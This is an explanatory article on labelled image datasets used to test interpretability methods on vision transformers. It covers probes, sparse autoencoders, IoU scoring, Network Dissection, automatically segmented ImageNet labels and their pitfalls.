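# Shared datasets for testing interpretability methods on images

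## Why claims about a model's internals need labelled data

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network represents internally and how it computes its answers. Its findings are usually claims about part of a network, such as that one unit detects dogs or that a group of components counts objects. Researchers have built image datasets to check these claims. Some contain photographs with a label for each small region, and others contain synthetic scenes with an exact record of every object the program drew. Both kinds provide ground truth, which is an answer that does not depend on the method being tested.

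A researcher might run thousands of photographs through the network, look at the ten that one unit responds to most strongly, and conclude that the unit detects dogs because nine of them show dogs. But photographs of dogs also tend to show lawns, leashes and owners, so the unit may be responding to one of those instead, and the researcher has looked only at the ten pictures that suggested the name. Checking the claim requires a large set of pictures in which someone else has marked the dogs, including many pictures of lawns without dogs.

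### How a vision transformer works

Most of the claims at issue concern the vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into squares and processes them as a sequence. For example, cutting a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, into squares of 16 by 16 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 image patches. Each patch contains 768 numbers, since every pixel has three colour values. The network multiplies those numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector for the patch, then adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position in the image. It also puts an extra vector at the front of the sequence, the CLS token (short for "class"), which doesn't correspond to any part of the image.

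The 197 vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, often twelve, each with two parts. An attention layer moves information between positions by updating each vector with a weighted sum of information from the whole sequence. Several "heads" do this in parallel with different weights. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Each part adds its output to its input, so every position carries a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. The CLS token accumulates information from the whole image, and the final layer computes the classification from that vector alone. For a network trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the result is 1,000 scores, one per class. Activations are the numbers the network holds at any point in this process.

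Attention in a ViT runs in all directions, so a patch's vector can hold information from other patches. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Sonia Joseph, 2024) lists as an open question why patches in the upper layers of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, hold information about the whole image. A patch's label records what that square of the picture shows, so it may leave out much of what the vector at that position holds.

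### Probes, features, heatmaps and circuits

The weakest claim about activations is that they contain a certain piece of information. Researchers test it with a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen property from the activations. The researcher records the vector *h* at some layer for many patches, labels each patch by whether it shows a dog, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for the dog patches and negative for the rest. If the probe also works on new images, the information "dog" is present at that layer, though the network may not use it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain, and warn that researchers still need to think about what they can conclude from the mere presence of information.

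A probe can find only the concepts it was trained to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains without labels. Researchers use SAEs because single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. In the notation of *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), an encoder turns a patch's vector *e* into a longer vector *z* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>(*e* − *b*<sub>pre</sub>) + *b*<sub>enc</sub>), where σ is a simple nonlinear function, and a decoder rebuilds the original as *ê* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>pre</sub>. Training pushes *ê* towards *e* while keeping nearly all entries of *z* at zero. Each entry of *z* is a feature, and the claim is that a feature stands for one thing a person could name. However, the training objective doesn't measure whether a person could name what a feature stands for. Chiaburu and colleagues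 argue that the conditions researchers do optimise, such as sparsity, may be necessary for the claim to hold but are not sufficient.

A heatmap scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the model's output, so it claims that the model labelled an image "dog" because of some pixels and not others. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes up an older complaint by Leavitt and Morcos that such maps often serve as aids to intuition, with no stated result that would prove them wrong. If a dataset records which pixels should matter, a heatmap that gives high scores to other pixels can be counted as wrong.

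The most ambitious claim is to have found a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a mechanism, meaning the sequence of internal steps from input to output. Supporting this claim requires intervening on the network. *Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025) compares this to a knockout experiment, in which a geneticist disables a gene to learn what it did. Intervention is also needed to show that a model uses an SAE feature. In *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal* (2024), Joseph gives the example of a feature that responds to pie but may play no part in how the model classifies pies. To find out, a researcher has to switch the feature off and see whether the output changes.

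### Three kinds of ground truth

Suppose a picture shows four red apples and a blue mug on a table. A model receives the picture with the question "How many apples?" and answers "four".

Ground truth about the image is a record of what the picture contains and where, such as which pixels show an apple and which show the mug. Ground truth about the task is a record of which parts determine the correct answer. Here the apples do, because removing one changes the answer from four to three, while removing the mug leaves it at four. Ground truth about the model's computation would be an account of how this model arrived at "four", and neither of the other records contains it. The model may have picked out each apple and counted, gauged the total area of red, or relied on the mug because blue mugs happened to go with four apples in its training pictures. The picture, the labels and the answer are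 the same in all three cases. In the last case, the mug would be a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer in a dataset without the reasoning the dataset's builders wanted to test.

Labels for the image and the task are easier to produce than labels for a model's internals. A person can outline the apples in a photograph, and a program that draws the scene can output the outlines automatically. If the question is definite, an annotator can find which objects matter to the answer by removing them one at a time and checking whether the correct answer changes. None of this work involves the model, so the same labels can be used to test any model.

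A researcher with the weights can inspect every number in a network, but a complete list of its multiplications does not settle whether the network is counting. People invented probes, SAEs and circuit analysis to get from the numbers to a description like "it counts". Running a second such method gives another description, but no known correct answer to check either one against. Work on one model would not carry over to another either, since, as Lee and colleagues note, two models can behave identically while relying on radically different mechanisms. The solution is to build a network whose procedure is known from the start, though it is then fair to ask how much it resembles a network that learned by itself. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still list evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems, along with the question of how interpretation relates to truth.

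Labels for the image and the task can still rule out many wrong descriptions, provided the data separate the alternatives. Lee and colleagues give an example from translation. A model renders "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "El doctor", and a researcher finds a neuron that drives the choice of "el". Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Then "this neuron responds to doctors" and "this neuron responds to men" fit the data equally well, though only the first would point to a bias. More examples like these would not distinguish the two descriptions. The apple picture has the same weakness if every scene with four apples also has a mug in it. A dataset builder who controls the scenes can fix this by leaving the mug out of half of them.

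A method can score well on internal measures and still miss most of the features it is meant to find, so testing it requires data whose true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on artificial data of this sort. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them, with a few features common and most rare. All four SAEs accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all among the most frequent, and the best found 43%.

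The team then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true features, and froze parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated interpretability score, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's knowledge. Neither experiment used images, but vision researchers rely on similar scores. When Chiaburu and colleagues compared the standard ones on vision SAEs, they found that the scores did not correlate with one another or with an automated test of whether a verbal description of a feature predicts where it responds. A feature can score very well on one measure and poorly on another, with no basis for choosing between them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, therefore match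 features against concepts that people have annotated.

### Images have no dictionary

Annotating concepts is harder for images than for text. A language model works over a fixed list of word pieces, perhaps 50,000 of them, and a researcher can often roughly translate an internal vector back into that list. Joseph points out that images have no such list. In her example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch could correctly be labelled "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". A feature that responds to everything yellow detects yellow perfectly but goldfinches poorly, so its score depends on which concepts the dataset's builders chose to label.

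Joseph used ImageNet's 1,000 class names to interpret individual patches of an image, with mixed results. She fed each patch's vector into the final classification layer, which normally receives only the CLS token. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the patches over the cat were labelled "cat" and those over the toilet "toilet", even though the network was trained to give only one label for the whole image. The same procedure labelled the middle of a green apple "bagel" and some children "abaya", a kind of robe. Because the layer can only output one of its 1,000 names, an odd label may mean that the network misidentified the patch or that the list lacks the right name.

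ImageNet is also coarse because it gives each photograph a single label. Joseph's example is a photograph of a man eating a burrito. The label is "burrito", but the picture also shows the man, his shirt and the cutlery on the table. A unit that responds to shirts will respond to this photograph, and a researcher who has only the label will count that as evidence that the unit detects burritos.

This kind of mistake happens in practice. In *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal*, Joseph recalls an attempt to have GPT-4 name units automatically from images with the active regions highlighted. In one set of frog pictures, the highlighted regions were the leaves, but GPT-4 kept naming the frogs. Her team tried masking out the frogs, but this often left GPT-4 with too little context to make sense of the images. Patch-level labels, which identify what each patch shows, would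 have exposed the error.

### The 2024 call for shared datasets

Joseph wrote her first post with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and published it on 13 March 2024. It introduced Prisma, an open-source toolkit that applies the standard techniques for inspecting language models to ViTs and CLIP. The post also included a long list of open problems, a couple of which were about data. One referred to patch-level labels that a contributor, Rob Graham, had made by running a segmentation model over ImageNet photographs. The labels give a separate mask for every object, such as a man, a shirt and a burrito in the same photograph.

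Joseph wanted to know whether CLIP has circuits for visual reasoning. She warned that CLIP might do badly on CLEVR, the obvious existing dataset, because its synthetic scenes and the questions about them are complex. That would spoil the experiment, since a model that cannot do a task has no working mechanism for it to find. She suggested starting with very simple tasks, such as two apples plus two apples makes four. No open dataset of such tasks existed yet, and she called creating one "a service to the broader research community".

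One commenter found it odd to call work on images crucial when, in their view, mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. They compared it to fusion power, where plants will eventually have to be built in many countries, but nobody should worry about that until one works. They saw basic technical feasibility as the main obstacle and thought that extending the research to images would do nothing to remove it. They did consider image work a reasonable way to diversify research, and Joseph replied that she mostly agreed.

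Another commenter answered that images might be the better place to establish feasibility. Image models are far smaller than language models of comparable skill, so there is less to explain. Researchers can also more easily construct realistic inputs for which the best possible output is known. An image autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then restores it, should return exactly the picture it received. For a network that stores a three-dimensional scene in its weights, researchers can build the scene in modelling software and look up the right value at any point. With language, nobody knows what probabilities an ideal model would assign to the next word, so researchers can judge an effect only roughly.

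This at least partly meets the objection, because a method is easier to improve when its errors can be measured. It applies best to the models the commenter had in mind, which generate or reconstruct images, and less well to the classifiers and CLIP models that Prisma supported. A known best output is ground truth about the task, so it shows how far a model falls short of the ideal but not how the model produced its output.

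The commenter also argued that researchers who study language models tend to look for things they already have words for, and suspected that much of what networks learn has no name. The commenter used "frobnoloid" as a stand-in name for a category that is useful to the network but unfamiliar to people. Patch labels can confirm that a feature matches "wing" or "burrito", but if a feature matches no label, the dataset can't show whether it is noise or a frobnoloid.

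By the autumn of 2024, Joseph was complaining that the field had no gold standard and that claims about which layers or models are more interpretable were often folklore. To test such claims, she announced a labelled dataset for vision transformers, in collaboration with the data-labelling company Pareto. Her own first post includes one such belief, flagged as unproven, that CLIP should be easier to interpret than a plain ViT trained on class labels because CLIP learned from captions. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) has since tested this with people, who had to predict where a feature would respond in a new image and describe what it represents. Features from four foundation models, including CLIP, were consistently harder for them than features from supervised ViTs of the same size. The study compared six models using 13,400 responses from 377 participants.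 Adding a seventh model would mean recruiting people again, whereas a labelled dataset, once made, can test any number of models.

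## How patch-level labels are made

A patch-level label usually starts as a segmentation mask, a map of the pixels that belong to one object or part. To make masks, a person or program finds the objects in a photograph, names them and outlines them. The dataset builder then resizes each mask to match the model's input and reduces it to the grid of patches. A mistake at any step can't be distinguished from a correct label in the final grid.

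### Finding, naming and outlining objects

Rob Graham made the labels in the Prisma toolkit's *Segmented ImageNet-1K Subset* (2024) fully automatically with Grounded Segment Anything, software that chains two models. A detector takes words such as "bird" and returns a box around each thing that matches, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues introduced in *Segment Anything* (2023), then turns each box into a mask. SAM does not name what it outlines, so if the detector mistakes a rock for a tortoise, SAM will still outline the rock cleanly and the dataset will label it a tortoise.

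Prisma's dataset card lists 12,000 images, with 10,000 from ImageNet's training set and 1,000 each from its validation and test sets. The validation part has since grown. The change log of the data repository, *segmented-imagenet1k-subset*, has an entry for 24 May 2024 that reads "expand validation set to all 5000". This is probably a typo for 50,000, the number of validation images in ImageNet. Prisma lists 64.8 MB of annotations for the validation images and 1.26 MB for the 1,000 test images, which also suggests 50,000. The card still lists 1,000, so two researchers who report results on "the validation set" may have used sets that differ in size by a factor of fifty.

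The card includes a sample record for a photograph that ImageNet labels "vulture". The detector returned four labels, with these scores: "bird" (0.50), "dirt field" (0.44), "vulture" (0.43) and "land" (0.28). The boxes for "bird" and "vulture" differ by at most two pixels on any side. The boxes for "dirt field" and "land" are identical and cover nearly the whole picture. The four labels therefore describe two things, an animal and the ground it is on.

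All four labels could be correct, and the overlap would be harmless if the detector applied them consistently. But a researcher who discards labels with scores below 0.45 would keep only "bird" and lose the name that ImageNet's annotators chose. If "vulture" scores above the cut-off in some photographs of vultures but not in others, a feature that responds to every vulture will appear to make mistakes. Researchers also can't choose the cut-off from the scores alone, because nobody has shown that labels with a score of 0.43 are right 43% of the time. Prisma reports no human check of the labels.

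### From masks to a grid

A ViT usually takes square images, so photographs of other shapes have to be made square. Prisma's loading code squeezes every photograph and its masks to 224 by 224 pixels. Another common method is to scale the shorter side to 224 pixels and crop the middle. A researcher who crops the images but squeezes the masks will get labels in the wrong places. In a photograph 500 pixels wide and 375 high, a point 100 pixels from the left edge falls in the third column of 16-pixel patches after squeezing, but in the second after cropping.

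The next step is to decide which patches contain the object. Let *M*(*u*,*v*) be 1 if the pixel at (*u*,*v*) belongs to the object and 0 otherwise. For a patch *p* that measures *P* by *P* pixels, the share of the patch that the object covers is *c<sub>p</sub>* = (1/*P*²) Σ *M*(*u*,*v*), where the sum runs over the pixels in the patch. There are three common rules:

- **Any pixel:** the patch gets the label if *c<sub>p</sub>* > 0.
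- **Majority vote:** the patch gets the label if *c<sub>p</sub>* > 1/2.
- **Mean value:** for a quantity such as depth, the patch gets the average *d<sub>p</sub>* = (1/*P*²) Σ *D*(*u*,*v*), where *D*(*u*,*v*) is the depth at each pixel.

Prisma's code uses the any-pixel rule and gives each patch a list of labels. A patch on the edge of the vulture could therefore have all four labels. *Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models* (Covert, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also allowed several classes per patch when it turned segmentation datasets into a test for ViTs. Majority vote removes most of the overlap between neighbouring objects, but not the overlap between "bird" and "vulture", since both masks can cover more than half of the same patch.

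Suppose an object of 40 by 40 pixels has its top left corner at pixel (10,10) of a 224 by 224 image, counting from zero. It extends to pixel 49 in each direction. With 16-pixel patches, it covers 6 pixels of the first column, all 16 of the second and third, and 2 of the fourth, and the same holds for the rows. It touches 4 × 4 = 16 patches but fills only the 2 × 2 = 4 in the middle. It covers at most 37.5% of any of the other twelve. With 32-pixel patches, the object touches four patches and covers at most 47% of any of them.

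| Patch size | Object's area, in patches | Any-pixel rule | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 6.25 | 16 patches | 4 patches |
| 32 pixels | 1.56 | 4 patches | 0 patches |

The any-pixel rule makes the object look too big. Of the area it marks, 61% is background, and one of the 16 marked patches contains only 4 object pixels out of 256. A feature that responds only where the object fills the patch would respond in four patches and be counted as missing the other twelve. A probe trained on these labels may also learn to recognise the surroundings, such as the water around a boat, because most of its positive examples are mainly background.

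Majority vote understates the object's size because it counts 36% of the object's pixels as background. If a feature responds to every patch that contains part of the object, the test will record twelve false alarms. With 32-pixel patches, no patch is labelled as the object, so any response to it counts as an error and a probe learns these patches as examples of "not the object". This happens mostly to small objects, so a test built this way would underrate features for buttons or distant birds.

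Researchers sometimes use large patches to keep attention maps small. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the number of patches, so halving the width and height of each patch makes each attention map sixteen times bigger, leaving aside the CLS token. When Joseph and Nanda introduced Prisma, they included a small ViT with 32-pixel patches because its attention maps, 50 by 50 with the CLS token, were small enough to inspect on screen. A researcher who studies that model with majority-vote labels will miss many small objects.

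The counts also depend on where the object falls on the grid. If it moves six pixels right and six down, it lines up with the 16-pixel patches, and the any-pixel count drops from 16 to 9. The majority count stays at 4 if a patch needs more than half its pixels covered, but rises to 8 if exactly half is enough. A dataset builder can avoid choosing a threshold by storing the covered share *c<sub>p</sub>* for each patch. These shares add up to the object's true area, which is 6.25 patches in the example. Researchers can also use them to leave partly covered patches out of a test.

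Averaging creates a different problem at edges. If the object is 2 metres from the camera and the wall behind it is 10 metres away, a patch that is 37.5% object gets a depth of 7 metres, although nothing in the scene is 7 metres away. A probe that correctly reads the depth of either surface from the patch's vector would be marked wrong.

Prisma's code also discards the confidence scores, so a "land" label with a score of 0.28 counts as much as a "bird" label with a score of 0.50. Any patch that no mask touches gets an empty list, which may mean that the patch shows nothing of interest or that the detector missed what was there. A test that treats an empty list as "no object" will penalise features that respond to missed objects.

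### Masks drawn by people

People drew the masks in several older datasets, so the labels don't depend on any vision model. These datasets differ mainly in what the annotators had to label. In ADE20K they labelled whole scenes, including walls and sky, which leaves few patches without a label. COCO has 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images but only 80 object classes, and a feature for anything else has no matching label. PartImageNet has masks for parts such as heads and wings in ImageNet photographs, so it can be used to distinguish a feature for wings from a feature for birds.

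ImageNet-S covers 919 of ImageNet's classes, with masks for about 9,000 training images and 40,000 validation images. However, it labels only one kind of object per image. In one photograph of a daisy next to a mushroom, only the daisy has a mask, so a mushroom feature's correct response to the mushroom would be counted as a false alarm.

People's outlines are not exact either. COCO's annotators drew polygons, which tend to cut off thin parts and round off corners. The effect on patch labels depends on the reduction rule. If an annotator leaves out the last two pixels along the right and bottom edges of the 40-pixel object, the any-pixel count falls from 16 patches to 9, while the majority count stays at 4. The any-pixel rule is therefore poorly suited to rough masks, whether a person or a program drew them.

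The main drawback of drawing masks by hand is the cost, which keeps these datasets small. Covert and colleagues cite the small number of images in segmentation datasets as one reason why it is hard to use them to train ViTs to identify what is in each part of an image. Testing requires far fewer images than training, but it still requires enough examples of each concept, and rare concepts may appear in only a few photographs.

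### Labelling all of ImageNet automatically

Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026) automated the process for ImageNet's entire training set in *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*. Their release, *multilabel imagenet 1k* (2026), has 2,193,717 masks for 1,281,167 photographs, or about 1.7 per photograph.

The objects were found with MaskCut, an existing method that needs no labels. MaskCut runs a photograph through a ViT from the DINO family, which was trained on images without labels, and takes the vector *f<sub>i</sub>* for each patch. It measures the similarity of two patches by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, *W<sub>ij</sub>* = *f<sub>i</sub>*·*f<sub>j</sub>* / (‖*f<sub>i</sub>*‖‖*f<sub>j</sub>*‖), then sets *W<sub>ij</sub>* to 1 if it is above a threshold and to nearly 0 if it is below. To divide the patches into two groups that keep similar patches together, it solves (*D*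 − *W*)*x* = λ*Dx*, where *D* is a diagonal matrix with each patch's total similarity to the others, and takes the solution *x* with the second-smallest λ. Patches with above-average values in *x* form one group and the rest form the other.

MaskCut treats one group as the object and the other as background. The object should include the patch with the most extreme value in *x* and no more than one or two corners of the image. The method then removes the object's patches and repeats the procedure, up to three or four times per photograph. In most of Chen and colleagues' settings, a final step refines the patch-shaped outline to follow the pixels.

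No single setting worked best on every photograph, so the team pooled the results of four. They shortlisted settings by how many objects each one found in 200 ImageNet-S images, then compared the masks by eye. For shortlisting, a mask counted as finding an object if their overlap was at least half of their combined area. This is a loose standard for labeling individual patches, because a mask twice the size of the object could pass. The team also tried the newer SAM 2 with automatic prompts, but the same settings gave detailed masks in some photographs and split or missed objects in others. Prisma's pipeline gives SAM a box for each object, so it may have this problem less.

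ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, which made it hard to label the masks. A classifier trained with every region of a guinea pig photograph labelled "guinea pig" would learn to give the background that label too. Chen and colleagues therefore trained only on regions that an earlier relabelling system, ReLabel, matched to the photograph's label with a confidence above 0.75. They averaged the vectors from DINOv3, a recent DINO model, over each region's patches, trained a small classifier to predict the label from the average, and then applied it to all the regions. In a photograph that ImageNet labels "Chesapeake Bay retriever", the classifier gave that label to one region and labelled others as a drake, a minivan and a garden cart.

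With a confidence cut-off of 0.5, 20.5% of the training images have two or more labels, and the average is 1.23 labels per image. The public release also includes labels with much lower confidence, some near 0.01, so users must choose their own cut-off. Even confident labels can be doubtful. For one photograph that ImageNet labels as a tench, a freshwater fish, *multilabel imagenet 1k* lists coho salmon at 0.89 and barracouta at 0.74 but does not list tench.

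To check accuracy, the team ran the same pipeline on ImageNet's validation set and compared the results with ReaL, an earlier set of human-verified labels. They sorted the images into five groups by how well the two sets of labels agreed, and a PhD student reviewed 50 images from each group.

| Comparison with ReaL | Share of images | What the reviewer found |
|---|---|---|
| ReaL has no label | 6.3% | 64% did show an ImageNet object, and the pipeline recovered a missing label in 94% of those |
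| Same labels | 62.9% | The masks were on the right object in 94% |
| Pipeline has extra labels | 13.1% | 74% of the extra labels were correct |
| ReaL has extra labels | 7.7% | 84% of the extra labels were correct, so the pipeline had missed them |
| Each has labels the other lacks | 9.9% | Both were correct but incomplete in 36%, only ReaL's were correct in 28%, only the pipeline's in 20%, and both had errors in 16% |

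These results suggest that the labels are mostly right and that ReaL is incomplete. But the samples are small. With 50 images, the true figure behind the 74% could plausibly be about 62% to 86%. The reviewer also judged the masks by eye and didn't measure how closely they fit. A mask can be on the right object and still extend a patch too far on every side, so the check gives no error rate for patches.

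Chen and colleagues also found that models trained on the new labels did better. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, rose from 84.0% to 85.6% on ReaL. This is good evidence that the labels are useful for training, where scattered errors tend to average out, but the same errors could change whether a feature passes when it is tested on its own.

The team attributes many of the remaining errors to the rule that each region gets one label. The pipeline has to choose between overlapping ImageNet classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "airliner" and "wing". Prisma's labels have the opposite problem, with several names for one region. The pipeline is also limited to 1,000 classes, so it may call any stuffed toy a teddy bear. MaskCut can miss small or partly hidden objects and merge objects that touch. Finally, attention carries information between patches, so the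 classifier sometimes gives a region the right name for the wrong reason. It may also label a patch of grass "dog" if the grass's vectors contain enough information about a nearby dog.

### When a vision model labels the test data

An automatic label is a prediction about what an image shows. It can serve as ground truth about the image only if it is accurate and the model under test had no part in making it. MaskCut's masks fail the second condition for DINO models, because MaskCut groups patches whose DINO vectors are similar. If a researcher uses these masks to test whether DINO's vectors show which patches belong to the same object, the vectors are bound to score well. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, studied this question with ADE20K's human masks instead, on images of 1,369 patches each.

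The problem can also arise when the two models are only similar. If an automatic labeller gets 10% of patches wrong, a feature that tracks the real objects perfectly will score 90%, while one that reproduces all the labeller's mistakes will score 100%. Models often make the same mistakes because they share training data. For example, Meta AI's *SA-1B Dataset* (2023) has 1.1 billion masks for training segmentation models, all generated automatically by SAM. A model trained on those masks has probably learned to place object boundaries where SAM does, which would inflate its score on Prisma's labels.

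Models can also influence labels that people have verified. For ReaL, six models proposed labels and people voted on them. Nobody reviewed an image if all six models agreed with ImageNet's original label, as they did for 25,111 of the 50,000 validation images. An object that all six overlooked could therefore go unlabelled. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel and Volkov, 2026), annotators worked with a model's suggestions and confirmed or used them in about half of the difficult cases. The suggestions may well have been right, but labels made this way depend partly on the model.

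Kisel and Volkov also found that much of the apparent weakness of multimodal language models at classifying images came from noisy labels and flawed test procedures, and that the models that relied least on supervised training were the most sensitive to label quality. Label errors could skew a comparison between a supervised ViT and CLIP in the same way. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same network is safer, because the network and its relation to the labeller stay the same. In either case, a researcher can have people label a few hundred randomly chosen images without seeing any model's suggestions, and check whether the ranking stays the same.

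## Testing features and probes against patch labels

A researcher can use patch labels to test a single unit or SAE feature by comparing the patches where it is active with the patches that have a certain label. They can also test what information a whole layer holds by training a probe to predict the labels from the layer's patch vectors. Either test can give a good score for the wrong reason.

### Comparing active regions with labelled regions

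The usual measure of how well two regions match is intersection over union (IoU). If *A* is the set of patches where a feature is active and *L* is the set of patches with the label, then

IoU = |*A* ∩ *L*| / |*A* ∪ *L*|,

which is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose 16 patches show a bird and a feature is active in 12 patches, 8 of them on the bird. The union contains 16 + 12 − 8 = 20 patches, so the IoU is 8/20 = 0.4. The feature covers half of the bird, and two thirds of its active patches are on the bird. The IoU is lower than either of these shares because it penalises both missed patches and false alarms.

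The score also depends on how the dataset builder converted masks to patch labels. The 40-pixel object in the previous section touched 16 patches but filled only four. A feature active in exactly those four would score 0.25 under the any-pixel rule and 1 under majority vote.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned IoU into a test for entire networks. They studied convolutional networks, an older design in which each unit produces a map of its responses across the image. For labels, they merged five existing collections, including ADE20K, into a dataset called Broden. It covers scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and a pixel can have several labels. A black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure for one unit has five steps:

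1. Run the Broden images through the network and record the unit's response at every location.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations.
3. Enlarge each response map to the size of the masks and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
4. For each concept, add up the intersections and the unions over the whole dataset, then divide the total intersection by the total union. Skip images that have no labels of the concept's type.
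5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

Because the totals run over the whole dataset, a unit loses credit when it responds in pictures that don't contain the concept.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the IoU cut-off of 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that only a small fraction of units pass, even in the network with the most matches. Scores are low partly because each unit is active at only about 0.5% of locations. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, the union is at least 5%, so even a unit active only on that concept can't score above 0.1. A unit that responds at random would score about 0.0046, so for this concept the cut-off is almost nine times the chance level and 40% of the maximum. For a concept that covers 12.5% of the pixels, 0.04 is the maximum. Because the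 same IoU means different things for large concepts like sky and small ones like doorknobs, scores are easier to interpret alongside the chance level and the maximum for each concept.

Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed how many units passed but not how the networks ranked. This supports their comparisons between networks more than the name of any particular unit. To check the names, they showed people 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. For names that other people had written, the figures were 91% and 82%. Broden had too few labels for the simple colours and textures that activate early units. In one disagreement, people said a unit detected windows and the procedure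 labelled it "chequered", but both descriptions may be right.

An experiment with rotated vectors gives better evidence that the matches are not accidents. The network's last convolutional layer had 256 units, which gave each location a vector of 256 numbers. The team rotated all the vectors in the same random way, replacing each unit with a mixture of all 256. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. If Broden had enough concepts to match almost anything, about as many should have matched the mixtures.

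### Applying the test to SAE features

Testing single units often works poorly, partly because a network may spread one concept over many of them. Stevens, Chao and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the patch vectors of ViTs (*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, 2025). IoU also works for SAE features, and the threshold is easier to choose because a feature's value is exactly zero on most patches.

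With so many features, some would also match a concept by chance. One of their SAEs has 24,576 features, so comparing each with the 1,197 concepts in Bau and colleagues' test would give 29 million pairs. The risk is greatest for rare concepts, and some concepts in Broden have only ten images. A researcher can guard against chance matches by choosing each feature's best concept on half of the images and reporting the IoU on the other half.

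A broad set of images also helps catch features that have been given the wrong name. Stevens and colleagues searched DINOv2 for a feature that detects Brazilian imagery and found one that responded to their pictures of Brazil. On ImageNet, however, it responded most strongly to lamps.

To test whether the network also uses a feature, Stevens and colleagues encode a patch's vector with the SAE, change that feature's value and decode the result. They then add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen feature changes, and pass the new vector to the layer that produces the output. By suppressing a feature for sand or grass, they could remove that material from a segmentation map without changing the rest of the scene.

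### Training a probe to read the label

A probe trained to predict patch labels from one layer's vectors can find information that the network spreads across the layer rather than representing in a single unit or feature. The test patches should come from different photographs than the training patches. Otherwise the probe may score well by recognising the photograph, since neighbouring patches look alike. Training and testing a probe at every layer shows where the information becomes readable.

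Li and colleagues applied this method to a label that describes a pair of patches, namely whether both belong to the same object. Psychologists call the grouping of features into objects "binding", and some cognitive scientists had argued that ViTs lack the machinery for it. The team drew 64 random patches per image from ADE20K in each round of training and used the human masks to label the pairs. If *x* and *y* are the two patches' vectors, their quadratic probe computes

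*P*(same object) = σ(*x*<sup>T</sup>*Wy* + *b*),

where *W* is a learned symmetric matrix, *b* is a learned constant and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The product *x*<sup>T</sup>*Wy* multiplies entries of *x* by entries of *y*, so the probe can compare the patches.

A linear probe, which scores each patch separately and adds the two scores, can't determine whether two patches belong to the same object. Take two patches from a dog and two from a cat. The dog pair and the cat pair have the same combined score as the two mixed pairs, because each patch appears once in both totals. The probe therefore can't give both matching pairs a high score and both mixed pairs a low one. In practice, it did much worse than the quadratic probe. Li and colleagues also tried a probe that first identified each patch's class and then compared the classes. The quadratic probe beat this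 one too, which suggests that the vectors hold information beyond class, such as which of two cars a patch belongs to.

Most pairs of patches in ADE20K belong to different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is wrong only 27.4% of the time. The table shows the best layer of each model and how many of those errors the probe trained on that layer avoided.

| Model | Accuracy | Reduction in errors |
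|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% |
| ViT-Large trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP ViT-Large | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE ViT-Large | 76.3% | 14% |
| Always answering "different" | 72.6% | 0% |

MAE (masked autoencoder) learned by filling in hidden parts of images. It has much the same architecture as the other models, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the signal. A simpler rule, which calls two patches the same object if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold, reached 77.2% accuracy. The trained probe reached 76.3% on MAE, which might look respectable without that comparison.

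To test whether DINOv2-Large uses the information, the team used the matrix *W* to identify the component of each layer-18 vector that the probe relies on, then shuffled these components among the patches of an image. They retrained a simple segmentation layer on the altered vectors. Its average IoU fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for object classes and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects. DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. In a second experiment, they used the human masks to replace each patch's component with the average for its object. This raised the score for individual objects to 37.0%.

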